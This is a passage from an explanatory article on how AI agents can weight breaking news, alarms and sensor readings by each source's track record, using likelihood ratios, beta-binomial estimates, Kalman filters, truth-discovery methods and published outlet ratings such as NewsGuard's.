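# Teaching AI agents to weight breaking information by its source's historical reliability

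## What can a source's past accuracy tell an agent about a new report?

Weighting information by its source means using the source's past accuracy to decide how much a report should change a belief. Juries do this with witnesses, and weather services do it with instruments. It has become an engineering problem because AI agents now trade, answer questions about the day's news, and respond to alarms within minutes of a first report. At that stage, the agent often cannot check the claim itself, and the source's past accuracy may be one of the few facts it has.

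These agents run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads its input, chooses an action such as a web search, a database query or a trade, then reads the result and chooses again. Reports reach the agent through search results, news feeds, software tools and messages from other agents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents when a question is asked and has the model answer from them. The model receives every report as text, so a wire-service bulletin and an anonymous post can look much alike unless something identifies each one's source and how often that source has been right.

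A trading agent might read a headline, posted by one account, that a government is about to suspend a tariff. Prices are already moving, as they did after a false tariff headline in April 2025, and an official denial could take half an hour to arrive. A security agent might receive an intrusion alert about one record in a server's log. Disconnecting the server would stop a real attacker but also cut off every customer. An agent running a cold store might get a reading of 9°C from a thermometer in a room that should be at 4°C. Moving the stock is expensive, but leaving it in a warm room would ruin it.

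A *source* is anything that issues information, such as the account, the detector, the thermometer, a person, a news outlet, a log or another AI model. A *report* is one claim or reading from one source at one time. A source's *track record* is its earlier reports together with what later proved true. Its *reliability* is how strongly its reports depend on the truth. Measuring reliability requires knowing both how often the source reports events that happened and how often it reports events that did not.

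### From a report to a probability

Before the report arrives, the claim already has some probability, called its *prior*. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1−p) and 20% becomes 1 to 4. In the form that *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) gives:

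posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the tariff claim has a prior of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The account reports 90% of the events that happen and 3% of those that don't, so its likelihood ratio is 90/3 = 30. Its report raises the odds to 30 to 49, a probability of about 38%. A second account reports 60% of the events that happen and 30% of those that don't, so its ratio is 2, and the same headline raises the probability only to about 4%.

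Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true. The first account reports 18 of these along with about 29 false ones, so 18 of its about 47 reports are right. The second reports 12 true claims and 294 false ones, so 12 of its 306 reports are right.

Many systems work with the logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, because this turns multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up. The claim starts at −3.89, the first account adds 3.40 and the second adds 0.69. *Discounting* a source means adding less because the source is less reliable.

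A source's silence is also evidence if the source was in a position to report. If the first account covers tariffs closely and has posted nothing, the likelihood ratio is 10/97, and the probability drops from 2% to about 0.2%.

The prior probability of an event can matter more than the quality of the source reporting it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. The prior for any one record is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, an alarm still means an intrusion only 66% of the time. For rare events, a source's false-alarm rate affects the reliability of its reports far more than its detection rate does. Lowering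 this detector's detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the 66% figure to 58%, while raising its false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

Axelsson expected human security officers to learn to ignore such alarms. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) cites experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys similarly did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had repeatedly given false alarms. But ignoring the detector altogether is also an error. An alarm that leaves the probability of an intrusion at 2% has still made one roughly a thousand times more likely than before, which is ample reason for a quick second look at the record. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

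Keeping the prior and the likelihood ratio separate lets one agent pass a source's ratio to another without passing on its own opinion of the claim. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) gives the example of a witness to the colour of a taxi, whose true-positive rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 10% give a ratio of 9. The recipient applies that ratio to its own prior, so a prior of 50% becomes 90%. *Intrusion Detection*, a UT Austin lecture on computer security, describes a detector with the same two rates watching traffic of which 1% is hostile. About 92% of its alarms are false.

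### Why "80% of its scoops were true" is not the chance that this one is

An agent can use the share of a source's past reports that proved true as the probability of a new report only if the new claim was as likely beforehand as the earlier ones. The most common mistake is to ignore this condition and, for example, give an outlet's new scoop an 80% probability just because 80% of its past scoops were true.

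Suppose each earlier scoop had a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. After the outlet's report the odds were 4 to 1, so the reports multiplied the odds by 16. The same ratio raises a new claim with a prior of 2% to odds of 16 to 49, or about 25%. The outlet is as reliable as before, but it built its record on claims that were more likely to be true to begin with.

A source's share of true reports can also understate how much weight it deserves. Suppose only half of an outlet's scoops proved true, but each had a prior probability of 2%. Its reports raised the odds from 1:49 to 1:1, a factor of 49. On any given claim, this outlet deserves more weight than the one with the 80% record, but an agent that ranks the two by their share of true reports will put it second.

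A source's record often reaches a model as a single percentage. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), an experiment on how language models weigh evidence, uses prompts stating that a source's earlier reports "were judged accurate" either 95% or 55% of the time. One percentage generally doesn't determine the two rates that a likelihood ratio needs, but it does if the source always answers a question with two possible answers and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. If that source is right with probability r, its ratio is r/(1−r), which is 19 at 95% accuracy and about 1.2 at 55%.

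*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) builds a benchmark on this symmetrical case. A source contradicts the model's answer and states its own r, and the model should switch answers only if r exceeds its confidence in its original answer. An agent that is 80% sure of its answer should keep it when a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, but its confidence should fall to 57%. If the source is right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch.

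For alarms and scoops, it is a poor assumption that a source is as accurate when an event happens as when it doesn't. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly, but it would be worthless because it would miss every intrusion.

### Sources at chance level, and below it

If a source is equally likely to report a claim whether or not it is true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and its reports should not change an agent's confidence in the claim, however busy or well known the source is. An account that posts 90% of the events that happen and 90% of the rumours that turn out false will have been early on nearly every big story, but its posts don't help an agent tell which stories are true. Being right half the time is chance level only on a two-way question, and only for a source that is equally accurate whichever answer is true.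 The outlet whose claims came true half the time, when they had a prior probability of 2%, did far better than chance.

A ratio below 1 means that a report is evidence against its own claim. Suppose "yes" and "no" seem equally likely, and a source that answers such questions correctly only 30% of the time says "yes". The probability of "yes" falls to 30%, so an agent that knows the record should lean towards "no". Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call such a source anti-reliable and give the example of an instrument with a reversed scale, which reads hot when it is cold. An agent that knows about the fault can still use the instrument. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, mention a used-car dealer whose praise for one vehicle over another is evidence in favour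 of the other.

It is less clear whether an agent should ever reverse a report in practice. Merdes and colleagues point out that systematic liars may be so few that a model which rules them out ends up with more accurate beliefs, because it never mistakes an honest source for a liar. People can also change what they say if they notice that others are assuming the opposite, whereas a swapped scale stays swapped. Reversal seems safest when the agent understands why the source makes errors. Otherwise, it is more cautious to treat the source as uninformative.

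### Bias and noise

When a source reports numbers, it helps to separate its bias from its noise. *Bias* is systematic error in one direction, which an agent can correct for once it knows the size. *Noise* is unsystematic error that can't be subtracted from a single reading, so the agent should give noisier sources less weight.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's record of sea-surface temperatures corrects for consistent bias and gives less weight to sources with more random error. Ships and buoys both measure the water, and ship readings are 0.12°C warmer on average. Huang, Thorne and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Reconstructed Sea Surface Temperature, Version 5 (ERSSTv5)*, correct the ship readings to match the more accurate buoys, then give each buoy observation 6.8 times the weight of a ship observation, based on the ratio of their random-error variances. Suppose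 a ship reads 15.62°C and a nearby buoy reads 15.10°C. Removing the offset lowers the ship reading to 15.50°C, and the weighted average is about 15.15°C. A plain average of the raw readings would be 15.36°C.

The same distinction applies to the cold-store agent's 9°C reading. Suppose the room is either at 4°C, the correct temperature, or at 9°C because the cooling has failed, and the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve. With a typical error of 2°C, the reading favours failure by about 23 to 1. With a typical error of 5°C, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, and the reading is barely worth acting on. But if the thermometer has a typical error of 2°C and is known to read 5°C too high, the corrected reading is 4°C. The 9°C reading is then strong evidence that the room is fine, but an agent that only gave the thermometer less weight would still treat it as evidence of failure.

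### Judging the content and judging the source

An agent can also assess the claim itself. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source (who to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for models that answer from web pages. A model shows "source discernment" if it changes its answer more when the source is more reliable, and "truth discernment" if it changes its answer more when the claim would bring the answer closer to the truth.

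An agent can judge a report by its content when it has something to check the claim against. It can run a piece of code, redo a calculation, compare a quotation with the original document, or notice that a company supposedly announcing a merger no longer exists. When a new account has no track record, content may be all the agent has to go on. Breaking news is usually hard to judge by content because the event is minutes old, no second document exists, and a false headline is as grammatical and plausible as a true one.

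Agents face this problem whenever they consult other agents. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that when a model lacks the knowledge to verify an answer, it judges the answer by how plausible it sounds, and can prefer a confident fabricated explanation to a short correct one. They propose that the model then evaluate the speaker instead, and they give it an interaction history of earlier questions and each agent's answers.

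A strange claim casts doubt on whoever makes it, so judgements of the claim and its source are not independent. Collins and colleagues asked people to rate claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Across their experiments, the source's perceived reliability affected how persuasive a claim was, and unexpected claims lowered the source's perceived reliability.

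Merdes and colleagues analyse a model, due to the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. Suppose an agent has 80% trust in a source, which then reports a claim with a prior of 2%. If a random source would assert the claim half the time, the report raises the claim's probability to about 16% and cuts trust in the source to 14%. This large drop in trust comes almost entirely from assuming a 50% chance of a random assertion. A careless news account could post thousands of different false stories, so it would rarely post this particular one. If the chance is 2% instead, trust stays at 80% and the claim's probability rises to about 80%. An agent should therefore count surprising content against a source only to the extent that an unreliable source would be more likely to produce it. If it marks down every outlet that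 reports something unexpected, it will distrust good outlets when they have news.

Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Both qualities vary with the subject and the occasion. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, a company's account may be an excellent source on its own product launches and a poor one on its own security breaches, so an agent needs a likelihood ratio specific to the kind of claim it is evaluating.

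## How should reliability be estimated from past reports?

An agent rarely knows the rates that go into a likelihood ratio, so it has to estimate them from earlier reports that someone has since checked. There may be only a few of these.

In the simplest case, a source answers questions with two possible answers and is equally accurate whichever answer is true, so its reliability is a single number r. A newcomer that has been right 3 times out of 3 has a higher raw percentage than a veteran that has been right 90 times out of 100, but a source that tosses a coin would also get 3 out of 3 one time in eight.

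The *beta-binomial* estimate allows for this. The agent treats r as unknown and starts with a beta distribution over its possible values. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, work like counts of right and wrong answers that the agent imagines having seen before the record began. After s right answers out of n, the distribution's mean is

estimated r = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, which makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, has a = b = 1. With this prior, the estimated accuracy is 4/5 (0.80) for the newcomer and 91/102 (0.89) for the veteran, so the newcomer's next answer should multiply the odds by 4 and the veteran's by about 8. The newcomer's estimate is also much less certain. There is a 90% chance that the newcomer's true accuracy is between 0.47 and 0.99, compared with between 0.84 and 0.94 for the veteran. One mistake would lower the newcomer's estimate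 to 0.67 and barely change the veteran's.

A source that either reports an event or stays silent needs two beta-binomial estimates of how often it reports, one for when the event happened and one for when it didn't. Suppose an intrusion detector has caught 9 of 10 attacks and raised no alarms in 20 harmless cases. The raw counts give an infinite likelihood ratio, so a single alarm would make the agent certain of an attack. The beta-binomial estimates are 10/12 and 1/22, which give a ratio of about 18.

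### New sources and the average of their class

An agent usually knows something about a new source, such as that it is a week-old social media account or a particular model of thermometer. It should start from the average accuracy of similar sources, and shift its estimate toward the source's own accuracy as the source builds up a record.

A short perfect record can be luck. If 1,000 new accounts are each right 60% of the time, about 216 of them will get their first three reports right. An agent that looks for perfect records will pick those 216 accounts, even though they are no more reliable than the rest.

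Setting a = 6 and b = 4 gives a class average of 60% and makes it count for as much as ten checked reports. The newcomer with 3 out of 3 then gets an estimate of 0.69, and the veteran, if it belongs to the same class, gets 0.87. The right weight for the class average depends on how much members of the class differ. Ten imaginary reports are about right if the accuracy of established members typically varies by 15 percentage points around the average. If it varies by only 5 points, the class average should count for about 95 reports, and the newcomer's three correct reports raise its estimate only from 0.60 to 0.61.

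This approach initially underestimates a reliable new source in an unreliable class, but the error shrinks as the source's correct reports accumulate. With the weaker pull toward the class average, 20 correct reports out of 20 bring the estimate to 0.87.

### Changing sources, different subjects and unchecked reports

Plain counting gives a report from five years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, but a source's reliability can change when an outlet changes owners or a detector gets new software. One remedy is to shrink the old counts as time passes. For example, an outlet might have been right 90 times out of 100 before a sale and 4 times out of 10 since. With a uniform prior, counting all reports equally gives an estimated reliability of 0.85. Shrinking the pre-sale counts to an eighth of their size lowers the estimate to 0.66.

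Fading old reports makes the estimate less precise when the source hasn't changed. If each new report shrinks the earlier counts by 2%, the record never counts for more than 50 reports, so the estimate keeps fluctuating however long the source stays steady. Fading is also too slow for a sudden change. If an agent learns that someone has hijacked an account, it should discard that account's record at once.

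Reliability also differs by subject. A company's account might be right in 90 of 100 posts about its products and 2 of 10 about its security breaches. Pooling them gives 84%, which is far too high for the next post about a breach. Keeping separate records leaves many subjects with almost no data. A compromise is to treat the source's record on other subjects as the class average for this one. If that record is given the weight of ten reports, the estimate for breaches is 0.55. If it is given the weight of only two, the estimate is 0.32. The lower figure seems more sensible here because the company has a motive to play down breaches but not product launches.

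A harder problem is that people check only some reports, and they don't choose them at random. For example, an outlet might publish 1,000 reports, of which 900 are true. If fact-checkers look for suspicious stories, they might check half of the false reports and 5% of the true ones. They would then have 50 false reports and 45 true ones, and the outlet would appear to be right 47% of the time. Selective checking can also make a source look too reliable. When a rumoured merger happens, everyone can see that the report was right, but when it doesn't, people may forget the story without marking it false. If 80% of a source's true reports get confirmed and only 20% of its false ones get refuted, a source that is right half the time will appear to be right 80% of the time.

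The best solution is to check a random sample of reports. If that isn't possible, an agent that knows each report's probability of being checked can weight the report by the inverse of that probability. In the fact-checking example, the 50 false reports count twice each and the 45 true ones count twenty times each, which gives the correct totals of 100 false and 900 true. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the agent also needs to know how many false rumours the source declined to report. Neither method provides this, so the agent needs a list of rumours compiled independently of the source.

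### Weighting numerical readings

For a sensor, the checked record is a list of errors. Their average is the bias, and their spread around that average is the noise, usually measured by the standard deviation. A thermometer that has read too high by 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7°C has a bias of 0.5°C and a standard deviation of about 0.16°C. A second thermometer, with errors of −0.4, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 0°C, has no bias and a standard deviation of about 0.32°C. The second thermometer's errors are smaller on average, but the first is more accurate once the agent subtracts 0.5°C from its readings.

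After removing the bias, the agent can combine sensors. Let two sensors with independent errors give readings x₁ and x₂, with error variances (squared standard deviations) V₁ and V₂. A weighted average gives weight w to x₁ and 1 − w to x₂, so its own error variance is

w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, that is, where wV₁ = (1 − w)V₂. Hence

w = V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = (1/V₁) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

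Each sensor's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, which is why buoys get more weight than ships in the sea-temperature record. Combining two sensors with variances V₁ and V₂ gives an estimate with variance 1/(1/V₁ + 1/V₂).

Say a good thermometer with a standard deviation of 1°C reads 5°C, and a poor one with a standard deviation of 2°C reads 8°C. Their variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimate is 5.6°C, with a standard deviation of 0.89°C. A plain average would give 6.5°C with a standard deviation of 1.12°C, which is worse than using the good thermometer alone. Ignoring the poor one is a smaller mistake, which raises the standard deviation from 0.89°C to 1°C.

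The *Kalman filter* applies the same rule to a stream of readings. In place of a second sensor it uses a prediction based on everything so far. If the prediction m has variance P and the new reading z has variance R, then

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = m + K(z − m)

K is the *Kalman gain*, which sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the reading, as a fraction of the gap between them. In the cold store, the prediction is 4°C with a variance of 1, and the thermometer reads 9°C. If the thermometer's variance is 4, the gain is 0.2 and the estimate moves to 5°C. If the thermometer's variance is 25, the gain is 0.04 and the estimate moves only to about 4.2°C. BaRe-Mem, a memory system for language-model agents, also uses the Kalman gain.

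Each reading reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − K)P, here 0.8. The filter then adds an allowance for any drift in the real temperature before the next reading. An allowance of 0.2 brings the variance back to 1, and the gain stays at 0.2 indefinitely. With no allowance, the gain would shrink towards zero and the filter would average all its readings, old and new. The allowance therefore has the same effect as fading old reports.

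The gaps can also reveal a faulty sensor. With these variances, the gap between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2°C. A working thermometer will occasionally produce a gap of 5°C. But ten gaps in the same direction that average 3°C point to a bias, which the agent should correct for, because the average of ten independent gaps would typically differ from zero by only 0.7°C. If the gaps fall on both sides of zero but are much larger than expected, the agent should raise R.

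Checking a sensor against a prediction works only if the prediction rests on something besides that sensor. A filter that relies on a single thermometer will gradually drift toward its faulty readings. After a sudden offset of 5°C, the gaps between successive readings and predictions are 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.6°C, and the gap eventually disappears because the estimate has reached the wrong temperature. A second thermometer would keep the gap visible, and so would a calculation of how fast a sealed room can warm.

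### Learning reliability from agreement

Often nobody has checked the earlier reports, but several sources have reported on the same questions. Accurate sources tend to agree because each question has only one correct answer.

The agreement rates among three sources are enough to estimate each one's accuracy without checking any answers. The method assumes that the sources answer two-way questions, make errors independently, and are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Two sources with accuracies r₁ and r₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). If c stands for 2r − 1, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect source, then twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals c₁c₂. If sources A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve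 A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, the square of A's c, so A's c is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem for medical records, where observers may record different answers for the same patient and the true answer is unavailable. Their method allows any number of possible answers and gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, which is what a likelihood ratio requires. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority answer, and alternates two steps until the estimates stabilize. One step uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each question, and the other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Both steps are described in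 the documentation for *DawidSkene*, Toloka's software implementation of the method.

Computer scientists call the wider family of such methods *truth discovery*. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) traces it to the need to resolve conflicts between noisy sources, such as those in databases and on the web. In TruthFinder, an early example, a website's trustworthiness is the average confidence in its claims, and confidence in a claim depends on the trustworthiness of the sites that make it. The basic version multiplies together the chances that each site is wrong and subtracts the result from 1, so two sites with trustworthiness 0.9 and 0.8 give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

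Agreement rates alone cannot show whether sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the three-source example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%. The agent therefore has to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. If most of them share a misconception, the agent will treat it as true.

The assumption of independent errors matters just as much. Suppose B and C are each right 60% of the time but agree on 95% of questions, because one copies the other or both rely on the same faulty data. Source A, still 90% accurate, agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The calculation then ranks A last, estimating its accuracy at 58% and that of B and C at 97%.

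It is also hard to tell which truth discovery method works best. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve methods and shows, using synthetic data, that testing them against only a few known answers biases the comparison. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built VERA, a platform that combines several methods, report that no single method suits every case. They also point out that very few observers can report at the start of a crisis. Truth discovery is therefore more useful for building sources' records from old stories, which many sources eventually covered, than for judging breaking news that has only one source.

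### Updating belief in the claim and the source together

Merdes and colleagues distinguish "outcome-based" estimates of reliability, which compare past reports with what happened, from "expectation-based" ones, which compare a report with what the agent already believes. An expectation-based agent updates both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source with each report, without having to wait for the outcome.

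In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either truthful or random. A report multiplies the odds that the source is truthful by p/a, where p is the claim's prior probability and a is the chance that a random source would have made the same report. If a is 0.5, reporting any claim with a prior below 50% lowers trust in the source.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model replaces the two types of source with a distribution over accuracy, from always wrong to always right. Merdes and colleagues start with a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1, which gives a mean trust of 0.67. If the source then reports a claim with a prior of 2%, the claim's probability rises to about 4%, and mean trust in the source falls to 0.51. A claim with a prior of 98% would have raised mean trust to 0.75.

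The surprising claim may be true, in which case the expectation-based agent has penalized the source for an accurate report. It has lowered its trust to 0.51, so the source's next report will have almost no effect on its beliefs. An agent that waited for the outcome and found the source right would have raised its trust to 0.75. The expectation-based agent would also come to trust outlets that repeat what everyone already thinks, even if they hadn't shown any skill.

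A rational agent will reverse this fall in trust when the claim proves true, provided it remembers how its beliefs about the claim and the source are connected. In the earlier example from Bovens and Hartmann's model, a claim with a prior of 2% cut trust in its source from 80% to 14% because a was 0.5. If the claim then proves true, trust should rise to 89%, higher than at the start. But an agent that has stored only the 14% figure will double the odds that the source is truthful and arrive at 24%. Merdes and colleagues trace this kind of error to the dependence that a report creates between the claim's truth and the source's reliability. An agent that carries forward only two separate numbers loses that connection, so it gives later reports the wrong weight and can reach different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order.

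Confirmation from other sources can also restore trust. If a second independent source, trusted at 80%, reports the same claim, trust in the original source rises from 14% to 55%. A third such source raises it to 83%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on people and found support for it, including for the initial loss of trust after an unlikely report.

Merdes and colleagues also tested how accurate these strategies are. In each simulated run, an agent received ten reports on one claim from a single source, whose true accuracy the researchers varied from 0 to 1. They compared agents using both models with an agent that kept its trust fixed at 0.66. When all three started with a 50% prior for the claim, their final beliefs were about equally accurate. All three did badly with a source that was usually wrong, because an agent that starts by mildly trusting a consistent liar takes the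 consistency as a sign of honesty. Giving the agents the claim's true base rate helped the Olsson agent with such sources. But when the base rate was extreme and the source was good, the Olsson agent did worse than the fixed-trust agent because it almost ignored the source's reports.

These results suggest that a system handling breaking news should mark a surprising report as unresolved and leave the source's reliability record unchanged until the outcome is known.

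### Published ratings of news outlets

An agent that has no record of its own for an outlet can look up a rating. NewsGuard, an American company, scores more than 35,000 sources from 0 to 100 in its *News Reliability Ratings*. Each score is the sum of points for nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects errors and separates news from opinion. NewsGuard considers sites that score below 60 generally unreliable.

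A score of 80 therefore mostly describes how a newsroom works. It doesn't mean that 80% of the outlet's reports are true, and it doesn't give a likelihood ratio. In NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report*, more than 99% of the local sites analysed passed the test of not repeatedly publishing false content, but only 70% passed the one on gathering and presenting information responsibly. Sites can thus get quite different scores even if they publish plain falsehoods equally often. The criteria also don't separate a newsroom's first reports on a breaking story from the articles it publishes a day later.

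Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared NewsGuard's ratings with five other sets, covering 11,520 web domains between them. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sets mostly put outlets in a similar order, but they use their scales differently. On a common scale from 0 to 1, one group of professional fact-checkers gave scores below 0.60 to 80% of the domains they rated, while Ad Fontes Media gave such scores to 29% of the domains it rated. An agent that applies the same cut-off to both sets will get very different lists of bad outlets.

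Scores for a single site can also differ widely. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, got 0.75 from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. To smooth out these differences, Lin and colleagues combined the sets other than NewsGuard's into one score, which accounts for 68% of the variation. Ashkinaze and colleagues used this score to measure reliability in their test of language models.

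Combining ratings removes the quirks of individual raters but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, not a bias they all share. A single score for an outlet also rates all its articles the same, although low-rated sites often reprint articles from agencies such as the Associated Press.

Critics say NewsGuard's ratings have a political slant. Washington Examiner's *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports an analysis by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, in which NewsGuard gave left-leaning outlets an average of 91 points and conservative ones 66. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) objects that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. The article links this criticism to AI because NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies as training data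 since 2023.

The argument has also led to a lawsuit. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, and a merger order effectively stopped the advertising group Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. The commission's chair had accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging unconstitutional retaliation. The commission dropped its demand in April, after a settlement that placed similar limits on three more advertising companies. A judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and the company appealed.

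NewsGuard replies that it applies transparent, apolitical criteria and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about their scores. Independent research offers some support. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined the database over time and across countries in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. A summary of the research, Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), reports no evidence of bias against conservative outlets. Lühring's explanation for the lower scores, quoted by ScienceBlog, is that small, strongly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency measures that the criteria reward.

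That explanation rebuts the charge that NewsGuard applies its criteria unfairly, but it partly supports the charge that the criteria penalise small outlets. A two-person site may have no published corrections policy and still report accurately on the local council. NewsGuard rated 70% of the Pennsylvania sites highly credible, which suggests that this isn't a general problem for local news. The figures don't show whether the remaining sites were less accurate or just had fewer formal policies.

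The gap between 91 and 66 doesn't show whether the ratings are slanted either, because it could reflect biased raters or a real difference between the outlets. Lin and colleagues' combined scores are some evidence that the ratings don't simply favor the left. Newsmax scores 0.29, but two left-leaning sites, Raw Story and Common Dreams, score 0.46 and 0.54, close to Fox News at 0.53. A direct test would check random samples of reports from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same score. If one group's reports proved true more often, the ratings would be unfair to that group, at least as a measure of accuracy. The comparison with China Daily has a different weakness, which is that a state newspaper may report trade figures accurately and still be worthless on its own government's conduct, and no single score can express both.

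Language models could rate outlets themselves, but their ratings raise the same doubts. Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models to rate outlets in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The models agreed closely with each other (average rank correlation 0.81) but only moderately with human experts (0.59). All eight showed a liberal bias in their default settings.

Published ratings can still give an agent a useful starting point. It can group outlets by score, check a random sample of each group's breaking reports, and use the results as the class average in the beta-binomial estimate. An outlet's own record will then gradually replace its rating, so a small site with a low score can raise its estimated reliability through a long run of accurate reports. Lühring and colleagues warn against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". With a cut-off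 of 60, moving from 59 to 61 changes an outlet's label, while outlets scoring 61 and 100 get the same one.

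## Why are first reports noisier, and when is it worth waiting?

A record that combines a source's first bulletins with its next-day articles overstates the reliability of the bulletins and understates that of the articles. Early reports usually contain larger errors, partly because they rest on fewer observations. When an earthquake struck the Chinese city of Yibin in August 2026, a disaster-reduction laboratory issued an alert for magnitude 7.7. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the laboratory's network produced that estimate five seconds after the quake, lowered it to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, and settled on 3.9. The official magnitude was 4.7. Two extra seconds of data cut the error from 3.0 to 1.0, and another ten cut it only to 0.8.

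Newsrooms also start with little information, perhaps from one witness, and they compete to publish first. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) note in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* that when rival outlets are running near-identical stories, verification can come second to the need to publish.

Early reports may also reach an agent because they are surprising. Suppose an accident injures 30 people and ten witnesses each estimate the number, with a typical error of 10. The average of their estimates will be close to 30, but the highest will typically be about 45. If the most alarming estimate spreads fastest, the agent will see that one first.

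An agent should therefore track a source's reliability separately for reports of different ages. Suppose that within ten minutes of a rumour appearing, an outlet reports 50% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Two hours later, after some phone calls, it stands by 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, a ratio of 90. For a claim with a prior of 2%, the early report raises the probability to 17% and the later one to 65%. If the agent has few checked reports of a given age, it can start from the source's overall record, just as it does for a new subject.

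### How long rumours stay unresolved

Zubiaga and colleagues measured how long rumours took to resolve, using 330 Twitter conversations about nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists followed the events and later marked 159 of the conversations as true, 68 as false and 103 as unverified. They also looked for the tweet that settled each rumour. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took over 14 hours.

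A rumour therefore becomes less likely to be true the longer it goes unconfirmed. Suppose that within five hours someone confirms 90% of true rumours and refutes 20% of false ones. That leaves 10% of true rumours and 80% of false ones still open, a likelihood ratio of 10/80, which lowers a probability of 50% to 11%. This works only for claims that someone could quickly confirm. News of a shooting soon brings a police statement, while a true rumour about secret negotiations may stay open for months. The measured times also leave out many cases, since the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129 of the 227 conversations they marked true or false.

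Before a rumour was settled, the tweets about it gave little indication of whether it was true. The median share that sounded certain was 62% for false rumours and 58% for true ones, and the median share that offered some evidence, such as a link, picture or quotation, was 89% for false rumours and 85% for true ones. An account's prominence was not much help either, because accounts whose followers far outnumbered the accounts they followed, most of them news organisations, were more likely to support a rumour than deny it, whether or not it was true.

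### Noisy measurement or efficient forecast?

Official statistics provide a cleaner test because both the first release and the later figures are on record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers to estimate the monthly change in jobs, and revises each estimate twice over the next two months. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), in *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, put the response rate at about 55% for the first estimate, 91% for the second and 93% for the third. Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs. For June 2025, the agency first reported a gain of 147,000 jobs, then a gain of 14,000, and finally a loss of 13,000.

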